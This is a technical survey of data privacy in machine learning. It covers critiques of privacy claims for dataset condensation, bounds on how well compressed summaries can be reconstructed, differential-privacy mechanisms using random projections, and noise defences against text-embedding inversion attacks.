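Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic examples, chosen so that a model trained on them does nearly as well. For instance, it can turn 50,000 photographs into 500 synthetic images. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) claimed that this also protects the privacy of the people in the original data, and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

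Their theory is about distribution matching, a method that adjusts the synthetic images until their average features match those of the private images. When the features are simple weighted sums of pixels, the result has a formula. If the method starts from m images s′₁ to s′ₘ, and the private images are x₁ to xₙ, the synthetic images are

sᵢ = s′ᵢ − mean(s′) + mean(x)

Removing one private image moves mean(x), and so each synthetic image, by an amount proportional to 1/n. Training adds up the model's losses on m synthetic images, so the total changes by at most a constant times m/n. Dong and colleagues assume that training picks a model at random, with a probability that depends on this total. One person's image can then have an effect of at most order m/n on which model is picked. For 500 synthetic images made from 50,000 private ones, m/n is 0.01.

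The synthetic images have no such protection. According to the formula, their average is exactly the average of the private images, so an attacker who has every private image but one can recover the last by subtraction. All the randomness in the argument comes from training the model, but in Dong and colleagues' threat model the attacker also has the synthetic images.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) also argued, in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, that the theorem assumes the privacy it is meant to establish, because its assumption about training describes the exponential mechanism, a standard differentially private procedure. They added that the formula describes a method that does almost nothing. If the method starts from a random sample of private images, their average is already close to the overall average, so it publishes them nearly unchanged. If it starts from random noise,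 it only shifts the noise to match that overall average, which can't noticeably help a model learn.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also found a serious mistake in Dong and colleagues' experiments, which compared condensation with training on a random 1 per cent of the private images. Dong and colleagues reported that a membership attack had an advantage of 92.8 per cent against the random sample and about 1.1 per cent against condensation. But they tested the attack on condensation over the whole collection, and the attack on the random sample over only the chosen images and an equal number of others. When Carlini, Feldman and Nasr tested the random sample over the whole collection, the advantage was 1.6 per cent, within the margin of error of the result for condensation. The advantage is this low because it is averaged over the whole collection, which hides how badly the few images used for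 training are exposed.

Condensing the data for privacy also reduced accuracy. The model trained on condensed data classified 59 per cent of test images correctly, while the best models trained on all the data exceeded 96 per cent. Earlier work with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise, had reached 64 per cent with a guarantee of ε = 2.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also tested condensation on two neighbouring datasets. They took a standard image collection and removed every image of one class except for one in the first dataset and two in the second. After condensing each dataset and training models on the results, they could always tell which dataset a model came from. The method started from random images, so its output varied from run to run, but never enough to hide the extra image.

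### Later tests of condensation

Some later work still made the original claim after this criticism. In *Connect the dots*, Odoh (2024) describes the link between condensation and differential privacy as proved, citing Dong and colleagues.

Zhao and Zhang (2025) ran a more careful test in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* They gave some training images the wrong label, because models tend to memorise such images, and then attacked models trained on the condensed data. The table shows how many of the mislabelled images the attack detected when it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 images from outside the training set. Random guessing would detect 0.1 per cent. MTT is a condensation method that imitates how a model's parameters change during training on the private data.

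| Method | Starting images | Accuracy (%) | Vulnerable images detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.3 | 18.0 |
| Distribution matching | Random noise | 72.5 | 0.24 |
| Distribution matching | Public | 75.0 | 0.18 |
| MTT | Private | 81.8 | 1.51 |
| MTT | Public | 80.4 | 0.18 |
| DP-SGD | None | 83.3 | 0.40 |

Most of the leakage came from the starting images. With distribution matching, the attack detected 88.9 per cent of the vulnerable images that had served as starting points and only 0.16 per cent of the others. The low score for MTT with private starting images is misleading. Its synthetic images looked almost exactly like the private photographs they started from, so anyone who received them could see what those photographs showed without running an attack.

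Zhao and Zhang conclude that DP-SGD offers the best compromise. In their test, MTT with public starting images leaked slightly less than DP-SGD, which is some evidence in favour of condensation. But MTT was less accurate, took about 100 times as long to train and had no guarantee against better attacks.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, attacked newer condensation methods by training their own model on the published synthetic images and examining its internal layers. They report detecting up to 77.6 per cent of members at the same false-alarm rate. This figure may be too high. For examples of members, they trained the attack on uncondensed images from the same collection. They also drew on a second collection, so the attack may have learned partly to tell the two collections apart.

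Researchers still propose condensation for sensitive data, including patient records in *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026). Other methods, such as those in *DP-GENG* (2025) and *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (2025), now build in differential privacy, so the guarantee comes from added noise rather than from the small number of synthetic examples.

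## What can be proved about reconstruction from a compressed summary?

A useful summary of one person cannot satisfy strong differential privacy, but it can sometimes satisfy the weaker guarantee that nobody can accurately reconstruct the person's data from it. The counting bound gives such a guarantee when the summary has few possible values. When the data and the summary consist of real numbers, a lower bound on the error of the attacker's best guess is more suitable.

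### How sharply the summary responds

Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of different summaries change when the input changes slightly. Suppose a clinic releases a patient's weight plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 kg. A 1 kg change in weight shifts the release by 1 kg, so the Fisher information is (1/5)² = 0.04. If the clinic halves the weight before adding the same noise, the shift is 0.5 kg and the Fisher information falls to (0.5/5)² = 0.01.

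The Cramér–Rao bound converts Fisher information into a limit on error. With Fisher information of 0.04, an unbiased guess, meaning one that is right on average for every possible weight, has a mean squared error of at least 1/0.04 = 25, or a typical error of at least 5 kg. But attackers can use biased guesses, and the limit doesn't apply to those. If the noise had a standard deviation of 100 kg, the limit for unbiased guesses would be 100 kg. If patients' weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, an attacker who ignored the release and guessed the average weight for everyone would have a typical error of only 15 kg.

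*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng et al., 2023) also covers biased attackers. It uses the van Trees inequality, an older result that adds the attacker's prior knowledge to the information in the release. If patients' weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 kg, the prior adds 1/15² = 0.0044 to the release's 0.04. No attacker can then have a mean squared error below 1/(0.04 + 0.0044) = 22.5, a typical error of 4.7 kg.

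For an input x of d numbers, and an encoder that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each output, the Fisher information is a matrix:

I(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x) / σ²

J(x) records how fast each output changes with each input. A second matrix, S, describes the prior and is large where the attacker already has a good idea of the input. The bound is

mean squared error per number ≥ d / (E[Tr I(x)] + Tr S)

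where E is an average over the prior and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Since I(x) is divided by σ², the bound shrinks as the noise shrinks and is zero when there is no noise. This is true even if the encoder keeps only one number in a thousand, so the bound does not show that compression alone provides any protection.

### Counting what the encoder discards

In August 2026, Hwang and colleagues, who include Maeng, proved a tighter bound:

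mean squared error per number ≥ (1/d) · Tr((E[I(x)] + S)⁻¹)

The 2023 bound adds up the information and then inverts the total, so one input value that leaks badly can hide how well all the others are protected. The new bound inverts the information matrix before averaging, so each part of the input contributes its own error to the average.

Suppose a record contains two people's ages, which are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 years. The encoder releases the first age with noise and discards the second. The table gives both bounds as typical errors per age, in years. The last row uses a separate version of the new bound for encoders without noise.

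| Noise in the first age | 2023 bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 14.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 14.1 |
| None | 0 | 14.1 |

In this example, the 2026 bound equals the error of the best attack. With little noise, the attacker learns the first age almost perfectly but still has to guess the second.

The noise-free version depends on the directions that the encoder discards. A direction is a way of changing several inputs together, such as raising one age by a year and lowering another by a year, which leaves their sum unchanged. If the columns of a matrix U list all the independent directions that never change the summary, then

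mean squared error per number ≥ (1/d) · Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹)

The proof relies on the encoder mapping many inputs to the same summary. Changing the input along a direction the encoder discards doesn't change the summary or the attacker's guess, so the attacker has only the prior to estimate that part of the input. The lower bound on reconstruction error is therefore high when the encoder discards many directions that are hard to guess, and low when the prior nearly determines them.

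### From 784 numbers to 64

Take an input of 784 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 and so a variance of 0.04. (A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers.) A linear encoder releases 64 independent weighted sums of them, without noise. The attacker learns the input exactly in 64 directions and nothing about the other 720, so the bound is

(720/784) × 0.04 = (1 − 64/784) × 0.04 ≈ 0.0367

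An attacker without the summary would guess the average for every number and have a mean squared error of 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2. Seeing the 64 sums lowers the typical error only to 0.192.

The best attack chooses, from all the inputs that would give the observed sums, the one closest to the average. This attack reaches the bound exactly, so no better bound is possible in this case. Hwang and colleagues confirmed that it reaches the bound in simulations with data of this kind.

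Real photographs are much easier to rebuild because their pixels are correlated. If 64 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in a collection of photographs, an attacker who knew a photograph's values along those directions could reduce the mean squared error by at least 90 per cent compared with guessing the average photograph. The same compression from 784 numbers to 64 would then protect very little.

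### Tests on real images

Hwang and colleagues tested the bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They produced the summaries with linear encoders and the first layers of image classifiers. One attack used a diffusion model (a type of image generator) as a prior to search for a likely image whose summary matched the stolen one. Another used a neural network trained to turn summaries back into images.

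Neither attack beat the bounds at the settings the researchers recommend. For linear encoders with random weights, the attacks often came close to the lower limit on mean squared error, which rose sharply once the encoder had fewer outputs than inputs. The 2023 bound stayed near zero when the noise was small.

The bounds were much looser for encoders that used deeper layers of a trained network, where the attackers' errors were often far above them. Hwang and colleagues could not tell whether the bounds understate the protection or the attacks were too weak. They tested the attacks on only 16 images per encoder, so the results are better evidence that the bounds are plausible than that they are tight.

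Mean squared error is also a poor measure of whether a picture reveals someone's identity, so Hwang and colleagues proved similar bounds for LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how similar two images look. These bounds are high when the encoder discards the details LPIPS is most sensitive to. They held in the tests too, but barely changed as the encoders compressed the images further, so they were less useful for comparing encoders.

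A recognisable reconstruction of an MNIST image may need very little information. Hwang and colleagues averaged all the training images of each digit and found that the average 0, 1 or 7 looked surprisingly like many individual examples. An attacker can therefore use the average as a reconstruction after learning only which digit an image shows, which is at most 3.3 bits of information. Any summary that lets a service recognise the digit must reveal those bits. The average of the cat images in CIFAR-10, by contrast, looks little like any particular cat in the dataset.

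### Where the guarantee stops

The bound holds on average, so it does not guarantee protection for each person. Maeng and colleagues point out that no bound can hold for one fixed person, because an attacker who always guesses that person's record would be right without seeing any summary.

The bound also doesn't depend on which information is sensitive. Suppose one of the 784 numbers is the result of a diagnostic test, and the encoder copies it unchanged as one of its 64 outputs. The encoder still discards 720 directions, so the bound is still 0.0367, but everyone who sees the summary learns the test result.

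Another condition is that the data must have a smooth probability distribution, which whole-number ages lack. For example, the encoder a + 101b + 10,201c turns three ages into one number and discards two of three directions. If the ages were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 years, the noise-free bound would guarantee a typical error of at least 16.3 years. But an attacker who knows that the ages are whole numbers can recover all three exactly.

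Digital images have the same problem, so both papers first add Gaussian noise to each image and bound the error in recovering the noisy version. Hwang and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who recovered the original image perfectly would still have an error of 0.1² = 0.01 relative to the noisy version, so a bound of 0.01 or less would not rule out perfect recovery of the original. But with much less noise, at a standard deviation of 0.01, an attack in the 2023 tests on CIFAR-10 achieved a lower error than the bound allowed, probably because the researchers' estimate of S understated what an attacker could know about images.

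For nonlinear encoders, the noise-free bound can be zero even when exact recovery is impossible. For example, an encoder that releases only the product of two ages gives the attacker one number for two unknowns. The direction in which the ages can change without changing the product differs from person to person, so no direction is discarded for everyone. The average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) therefore has full rank, and the bound is zero.

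Hwang and colleagues often avoid a zero by treating a direction as discarded if its average response is below a threshold of 0.0001 times the largest. This can make the bound wrong, because the theorem's guarantee holds only with a threshold of zero. Suppose an encoder releases one age exactly and a second age divided by 1,000, without noise. The second response is a millionth of the first on this scale, so it counts as discarded, but an attacker can multiply by 1,000 and recover the age. In the researchers' tests, a threshold of 0.01 produced noise-free LPIPS bounds that attacks beat. They chose 0.0001 because it gave the tightest bounds that no attack beat, so a bound computed this way depends partly on the attacks they tried.

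### Little information per entry

In *Compressed Regression*, Zhou, Lafferty and Wasserman (2008) measured privacy by the average information that a release reveals about each entry in a table. Their method compresses n people's records, each with p attributes, into m rows that are random weighted sums of all the records. Researchers can use these rows to find which attributes predict an outcome, such as a disease.

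If the entries have a mean square of at most P, and the publisher adds noise with variance γ² to the compressed table Z, then

I(X;Z) / (np) ≤ (m/n) · log(1 + P/γ²)

Suppose a hospital compresses 10,000 records with 100 attributes each into 100 rows, with noise a tenth as large as the typical entry. The bound is 0.01 × log₂ 101, or about 0.067 bits per entry. If the number of compressed rows stays fixed, the bound approaches zero as the number of patients grows.

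The bound's weakness is that it limits only the average over entries. The total across the million entries may be as high as 67,000 bits. If the hospital instead published 100 patients' records with the same noise and nothing about the other 9,900, the release would satisfy the same bound, but those 100 patients would have almost no privacy.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not rule out recovering detailed data about a few people. If only a handful of patients have a rare disease, the column for that disease is almost all zeros, and an attacker who knows the random weights may be able to find those patients by compressed sensing. The researchers reply that the publisher keeps the weights secret and that such a column contributes little to predictions, but this defence fails if someone leaks the weights.

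They also give a version of the bound for compression without added noise, (m/2n) · log(2πeP), but its proof contains an error. It assumes that a real number has zero remaining entropy once it is known exactly, but the differential entropy used in the proof is minus infinity in that case. The formula is also negative when P is below about 0.058, and mutual information cannot be negative. An exact real number can carry unlimited information, so a bound of this type needs noise or rounding.

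### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines privacy as a limit on an attacker's probability of success. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The data owner specifies a distribution D for the data X and a rule for what counts as a successful guess, such as recovering a record to within a set error. A procedure M is PAC private with parameter δ if no attacker who knows D and M and sees M(X) can succeed with probability 1 − δ or more. The definition allows the attacker unlimited computing power.

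Publishing an exact average can satisfy this definition, even though it fails differential privacy. Xiao and Devadas give the example of n independent values from a normal distribution. Someone who sees only their average cannot recover all the values.

Mutual information limits how much the release can help. If s₀ is the best success rate without the release and s is the rate with it, then

s · ln(s/s₀) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − s₀)) ≤ I(X; M(X))

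with the information in nats. Suppose a server chooses by coin flip whether to include each patient in a calculation, and an attacker wants to know whether Ann was included. The attacker is right half the time without the result. If the mutual information is 0.02 nats, the success rate can rise to at most about 60 per cent.

The same amount of information allows a much larger relative gain when the guess is unlikely. The limit would let an attacker who otherwise had a one in a million chance of guessing Ann's whole record succeed 0.29 per cent of the time, nearly 2,900 times as often. The formula also gives no limit for an exact average of real numbers, because the mutual information is infinite. Xiao and Devadas use simulations to work out how much noise a procedure needs, so the data owner does not have to analyse the procedure mathematically.

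The guarantee applies only to the chosen distribution and rule for success. A guarantee against recovering a whole record may not prevent someone from learning a diagnosis. Hwang and colleagues add that nobody had evaluated the resulting bounds for encoders against realistic attacks.

### Privacy from uncertainty in the data

The clinic's one-bit summary looked safe while the attacker did not know the other patients' diagnoses. Researchers call this kind of guarantee noiseless privacy. A function f satisfies it if, for every person i, any two values a and b of that person's data, and every set B of possible outputs,

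Pr(f(X) ∈ B | Xᵢ = a) ≤ e^ε · Pr(f(X) ∈ B | Xᵢ = b) + δ

The probability is over what the attacker does not know about everyone else.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) study a related guarantee for an exact average in *Data Reconstruction* and prove it in the full version of the paper. Suppose 10,000 people each independently answer yes with probability 30 per cent, and someone publishes the exact share of yes answers. By symmetry, an attacker who sees the share must assign each person a probability of having answered yes equal to that share. The share will usually be between 29.1 and 30.9 per cent, so the attacker's estimate for any one person barely moves from 30 per cent.

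A published average can reveal more about individuals when one answer is rare. Suppose 10,000 people answer a question, and each has a one in 100 million probability of saying yes. If the published share is above zero, almost certainly exactly one person said yes. An attacker who picks someone at random and guesses that they said yes is then right about one time in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the original probability. The method in the paper therefore withholds the average if it is too close to 0 or 1. For 10,000 people, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it publishes nothing if the share is below about 13 per cent or above about 87 per cent.

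The proof assumes that people's answers are independent, which may be false. Suppose a company has 6,000 employees at one site and 4,000 at another, and an infection always spreads to everyone at a site or to nobody. If the company publishes that exactly 40 per cent of its employees are infected, anyone who knows where an employee works can tell whether that employee is infected.

### What counts as reconstruction?

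All these guarantees need a definition of a successful attack, and a general one is hard to find. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a collection of images that almost always includes the Mona Lisa. An attacker who produces the Mona Lisa after seeing a model trained on the collection may have learned nothing from the model.

One earlier definition deals with this by comparing the attacker with the best fixed guess made without seeing the release. But suppose half the images in a large collection are copies of the Mona Lisa and the others are photographs of private citizens. Guessing the Mona Lisa would almost certainly succeed, so no attacker could do noticeably better than this baseline. Under this definition, even recovering a citizen's photograph from the model would not count as a privacy breach.

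A second approach ignores any guess whose chance of matching a fresh collection from the same source exceeds some threshold. This solves the Mona Lisa problem, but no single threshold suits every case. If the attacker has to guess one bit from a list of random bits, every guess matches a fresh list half the time. A threshold below one half would therefore exclude every guess, and every release would count as safe, including a copy of the whole list.

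Cohen and colleagues instead use the attacker's own guess as the baseline. Let S be the real dataset, let T be a fresh dataset from the same distribution, and let z be the guess that the attacker makes after seeing a release computed from S. The release procedure is Narcissus-resilient if, for every attacker,

Pr(z matches S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(z matches T) + δ

The definition is named after Narcissus, who in Greek myth became obsessed with his own reflection. Producing the Mona Lisa does not count as a success because it matches both datasets, while a private citizen's photograph would normally match only S. If the attacker has to name k positions in a list of random bits and give their values, a successful attack must be right with probability noticeably higher than 2^−k. Cohen and colleagues show that suitable choices of what counts as a match and how the datasets are drawn turn versions of this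 definition into differential privacy, resistance to membership inference or the security of encryption.

The definition still has to specify what the attacker knew beforehand. In the example where a table's owner published only whether paired bits differed, an attacker with a list of candidate rows could identify the real ones. Kaplan and colleagues ask whether that attacker extracted the rows from the release or already had them. Confirming a row that the attacker already knew was in the table is hardly a reconstruction, but the answer is less clear if the attacker was 99 per cent sure, or 10 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues therefore proposed a version of the definition in which the attacker knows only a range of populations the data might have come from and how likely each one is.

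They stress that their definition covers only extraction, and does not stop an attacker from learning sensitive facts about the people in the data.

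## What does compression contribute when randomness is added?

Compression can make a differentially private release more accurate, but the privacy comes from the noise. The standard way to add noise to a vector is the Gaussian mechanism. The curator first clips each person's vector, which means shortening any vector longer than a limit C to length C. Clipping bounds the sensitivity Δ, measured here as the length of the largest change that replacing one person can cause. The curator then adds independent Gaussian noise to every number in the summary, with standard deviation

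σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This formula is valid only for ε below 1, and even there it requires more noise than necessary. In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Balle and Wang (2018) derived the exact amount of noise needed, which reduced the noise variance by at least a third in their experiments.

### The price of a longer summary

The number of dimensions, d, does not appear in the formula. Each number in the summary gets noise with standard deviation σ, so the total length of the noise is about σ√d.

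Suppose ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and the curator clips vectors to length 1. Two such vectors can point in opposite directions, so Δ is 2 for a release of one person's vector and 2/n for an average over n people. The table shows how much noise the formula requires.

| People averaged | Noise per number | Total length, 768 numbers | Total length, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 537 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
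| 100,000 | 0.00019 | 0.0054 | 0.0016 |

Balle and Wang's exact calculation would lower the first figure from 19.4 to about 14, which does not change the conclusion. One person's vector has a length of at most 1, so noise of length 155 still hides it after compression. If two users have exactly opposite vectors, the best guess at which of them produced a noisy vector is right only 52 per cent of the time.

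An average over 100,000 people is accurate with or without compression. Compression matters most for mid-sized groups. For 1,000 people, the added noise could be as large as the average in 768 dimensions, but may be tolerable in 64.

Compression also introduces an error, because 64 numbers cannot represent everything that 768 can. The case for compressing an average weakens as the average includes more people. For 1,000 people, compression improves overall accuracy if the part it discards is shorter than about 0.51. For 100,000 people, that part would have to be shorter than 0.005.

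The curator must also choose the encoder without using the private data, or train it with differential privacy, because otherwise the encoder can leak information about that data. A public random projection meets this condition. *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2012) describes a method that applies such a projection and then adds Gaussian noise. The noise must be scaled to the sensitivity of the particular matrix, since some matrices magnify a change in one person's data more than others.

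### When a secret projection supplies the noise

A random projection can also provide differential privacy by itself if the matrix stays secret and the data meets certain conditions. Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2012), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy*, explain why with a simple case. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, and xᵢ is 1 if patient i has an illness and 0 otherwise. The clinic draws a secret random number gᵢ for each patient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and publishes

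g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + gₙxₙ

This sum is normally distributed with mean 0, and its variance is the number of patients who are ill. If 1,000 patients are ill, one more case raises the variance to 1,001. This changes the probabilities of the possible outputs by less than 1 per cent, except for extreme outputs with a total probability of about one in 100,000. But if nobody is ill, the sum is exactly 0, and a single case almost certainly makes it nonzero. How well the procedure protects a patient therefore depends on how many others in the dataset are ill.

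Blocki and colleagues solve this by altering the data in a publicly known way. The clinic could replace every 0 with 0.316, whose square is 0.1. The variance is then at least 1,000 whatever the patients' diagnoses, and anyone can correct for the change when estimating the number of cases.

Anyone can estimate the variance, and so the number of cases, from repeated draws. With 1,000 cases and no alteration, 200 draws give the number to within about 100, with a privacy loss of ε ≈ 0.07. Adding Gaussian noise directly to the count would give an error of about 70 for the same privacy guarantee, so the projection is worse here. The projection has an advantage when a table has many attributes. A curator can publish the projected table once, and others can use it to estimate how much the data varies in any direction they choose, with an error that does not grow with the size of the table.

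#### Conditions on the data

For a table X with one row per person, the curator publishes ΦX, where Φ is a secret matrix of random numbers with k rows. As in *Compressed Regression*, each published row mixes everyone's records, and the published table has fewer rows than X but just as many attributes.

*Differential Privacy with Compression* (Zhou, Ligett and Wasserman, 2009) analysed this method before Blocki and colleagues did. It proved a restricted form of differential privacy, which compares only datasets with similar correlations between attributes. The proof requires more people than attributes, columns scaled to the same length, and no combination of attributes that is close to zero for everyone. The curator must also discard any rare output and draw a new matrix. In the paper's worst case, the number of attributes must grow more slowly than the sixth root of the number of people,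 which is 10 for a million people.

Lev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism*, give a simpler condition and a tighter bound. Let λ be the smallest value, over all directions v of length 1, of

Σᵢ (xᵢ·v)²

This is small if there is a direction in which almost every record is close to zero, such as a column for a disease that only one person has. Lev and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the projected table, which has the same effect on the guarantee as raising λ by σ². With γ = (λ + σ²)/C², and provided that γ is large enough, removing one person's record is private with

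ε ≤ k/(2γ²) + √(2k ln(1/δ)) / γ

Compression improves the guarantee here by reducing the number of mixed rows published, which lowers k, and by shortening the records, which can raise λ. For n people with d numbers each, λ is at most nC²/d. Suppose a service publishes 1,000 mixed rows computed from the vectors of 100,000 users, without added noise. If the vectors all have length 1 and point evenly in all directions, ε is about 1.2 when each vector has 768 numbers and about 0.1 when each has 64. Real embeddings are much less evenly spread, so their protection would be weaker.

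A curator often cannot guarantee a minimum λ for every possible dataset. The safe assumption is then λ = 0, in which case all the protection comes from the added noise.

Privacy also depends on the kind of random matrix. *Randomness Efficient Fast-Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform with Applications in Differential Privacy and Compressed Sensing* (2014) proves that several well-known sparse matrices, which are faster to apply than dense ones, do not preserve differential privacy. *Near-Optimal Private Linear Regression via Iterative Hessian Mixing* (2026) applies dense projections to regression. Dense projections give accurate private regression but do not speed it up, so *The Fast Mixing Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a faster alternative.

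#### If the matrix leaks

All of this protection depends on keeping Φ secret. An attacker who knows Φ and everyone's record except Ben's can subtract the other people's contributions from ΦX. This leaves Ben's record multiplied by known numbers, so the attacker can recover it exactly by division. An attacker who knows only Φ has too few equations to solve for the whole table, but this is the average-case protection that *Compressed Regression* offers, and it can fail for individuals.

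The curator must also draw a new matrix for every release. If the curator used the same secret matrix before and after Ben left, the attacker could subtract one release from the other and get rows that are all multiples of Ben's record. The attacker would then know the record up to a single unknown scaling factor.

A chat service can't protect individual users by applying one secret projection to all their vectors, because an attacker who obtained enough pairs of original and projected vectors could solve for the projection matrix.

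### Sharing the encoder and keeping the summary

The noise needed to protect one person's vector is ruinous only if the vector leaves that person's device. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, avoid this problem by sharing a private version of the encoder and keeping each summary with its owner. They assume that a good model for user i has d parameters of the form

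wᵢ = Uvᵢ

where U is a matrix shared by all users and vᵢ is a short vector of k numbers for that user alone.

In each round, every user's device fits its own vᵢ to some of its data, uses other data to compute a gradient for U, and sends that gradient to the server. The server clips the gradients, averages them, adds Gaussian noise and updates U. After the last round, the server sends U to everyone, and each device fits a final vᵢ that it never shares. The privacy guarantee covers a user's entire dataset, not just one record. It applies to what the server publishes, so in this basic form users must trust the server with their gradients.

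With n users and m records each, the extra prediction error is at most of the order of

d²k/(n²ε²) + d/(nm) + k/m

This expression leaves out logarithms and a factor that multiplies the first two terms and grows when the users' vectors vary little in some direction. The first term is the error added by privacy, which falls quickly as more users join and is smaller than in the best earlier result by a factor of roughly dk. The last term is the error from learning k numbers from one user's own records. Without a shared encoder, each user would have to learn all d parameters alone, with an error of around d/m. Compression therefore reduces both the noise in the shared part and the amount of data each user needs.

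Snedeker and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no predictions, a random projection can make the error bound independent of d, but their result does not provide an efficient algorithm.

The chat service could use this design if its users' devices stored the 64 numbers and ran the part of the model that uses them. If the service stores the numbers, differential privacy for U does not protect them from a thief.

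### Small noise on text embeddings

Companies that store embeddings need them to stay useful for search, so researchers have tested much smaller amounts of noise. Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise to GTR-base vectors, then ran ten rounds of Vec2Text, their attack that rebuilds text by repeated correction. The table shows average search quality across a set of public tests and the BLEU score of the rebuilt text.

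| Noise per number | Search quality (nDCG@10) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Morris and colleagues write that noise of 0.1 preserves search and lowers BLEU by 10 per cent, but the appendix shows this effect at 0.001. Anyone who followed the main text would break their search system.

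Noise of 0.01 provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, even though it ruins the reconstructions and lowers search quality by only 2 per cent. It is nearly 2,000 times smaller than the noise of 19.4 in the first example, and for vectors clipped to length 1 it corresponds to an ε of about 21,000.

The noise also does little against an attacker who has a list of candidate texts. In 768 dimensions the noise has a total length of 0.28, but its standard deviation in any one direction is only 0.01. If two candidates have embeddings 0.5 apart, the noise would have to move the vector more than 0.25 toward the wrong one, or 25 standard deviations, to make it look closer.

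#### Removing the noise

Morris and colleagues trained their attack on clean vectors and warned that training with noise might improve it. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (August 2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues showed that removing the noise first works much better than just training on noisy vectors.

Their attacker can query the encoder but receives only noisy vectors, even for texts the attacker chose. Querying one text ten times is enough to estimate the noise level to within about 1 per cent. The attacker then trains a neural network h to remove noise from a vector y. Normally this would require clean vectors to compare with, but for Gaussian noise the attacker can estimate the squared error without them:

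‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

Here div h(y) measures how strongly the network's output follows changes in its input. A network that returned y unchanged would have div h(y) = d. Its estimated error would be dσ², which equals the average squared length of the noise, and training lowers this estimate.

The attacker next trains a Vec2Text model on the denoised vectors and fine-tunes the two networks together. During the correction rounds, the attacker also denoises the vector of each guess. Without this step, the attack would compare two noisy vectors, and the noise in their difference would have a typical length of 0.39 instead of 0.28.

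The table shows BLEU scores for texts cut to 32 tokens, with noise of 0.01. GTE-base is another open encoder.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Trained on denoised vectors | 48.8 | 31.5 |
| No noise to remove | 62.5 | 43.9 |

The denoising attack recovered most of what the noise had appeared to protect. It also worked at noise levels it had not been trained on, and still scored 39.7 on GTR-base when the noise was twice as large. It scored only 7.9 on news articles, but the attack on clean vectors scored only 10.2 there.

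A real attacker could probably do better. Many companies use public encoders, which anyone can run without noise to produce training examples. Even with a noisy interface, an attacker could query each training text many times and average the results.

### Noise that depends on distance

Some researchers relax differential privacy so that a single person's vector can stay useful. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, use a definition that takes into account the distance d(x, x′) between two possible inputs:

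Pr(M(x) ∈ O) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr(M(x′) ∈ O)

With ε = 10, replacing a text with one whose embedding is 0.1 away can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 2.7. At a distance of 1, the factor can reach 22,000. The noise could therefore make it hard to tell which surname appears in a doctor's note, while leaving it obvious that the text is a doctor's note.

A standard way to satisfy this definition is to add noise z with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖). The average length of this noise is the number of dimensions divided by ε, so compression shortens it more than it shortens Gaussian noise. At ε = 10, cutting the summary from 768 numbers to 64 reduces the average length from 77 to 6.4.

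Tsai and colleagues added more noise to the dimensions that reveal a chosen concept, such as names or diseases. To find these dimensions, they embedded sentences with and without the sensitive words and trained a classifier to tell them apart using as few dimensions as possible. They attacked the noisy vectors with Vec2Text. With ε = 10, on a collection of sentence pairs, the attack recovered 19.3 per cent of sensitive words, compared with 22.3 per cent for equal noise in every dimension and 60.1 per cent for no noise. The usefulness score was 65.3, compared with 60.7 for equal noise and 74.3 for no noise.

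There are several reasons to treat this as a modest improvement rather than a guarantee for the chosen concept:

- Dimensions that the classifier ignores get almost no noise. For a difference between texts that lies only in those dimensions, the exponent in the guarantee can be about 1,000 times larger than with equal noise.
- The attacks did not try to remove the noise. The simplest attack, which only predicts which words a text contains, also withstood the noise better than Vec2Text. At ε = 5 it still found 17.6 per cent of sensitive words, while Vec2Text found 4.3 per cent.
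- On clinical notes, the attack's accuracy for a patient's sex fell from 88 to 28 per cent. A coin flip would be right about half the time, so the low figure mostly reflects reconstructions that lacked the right word.

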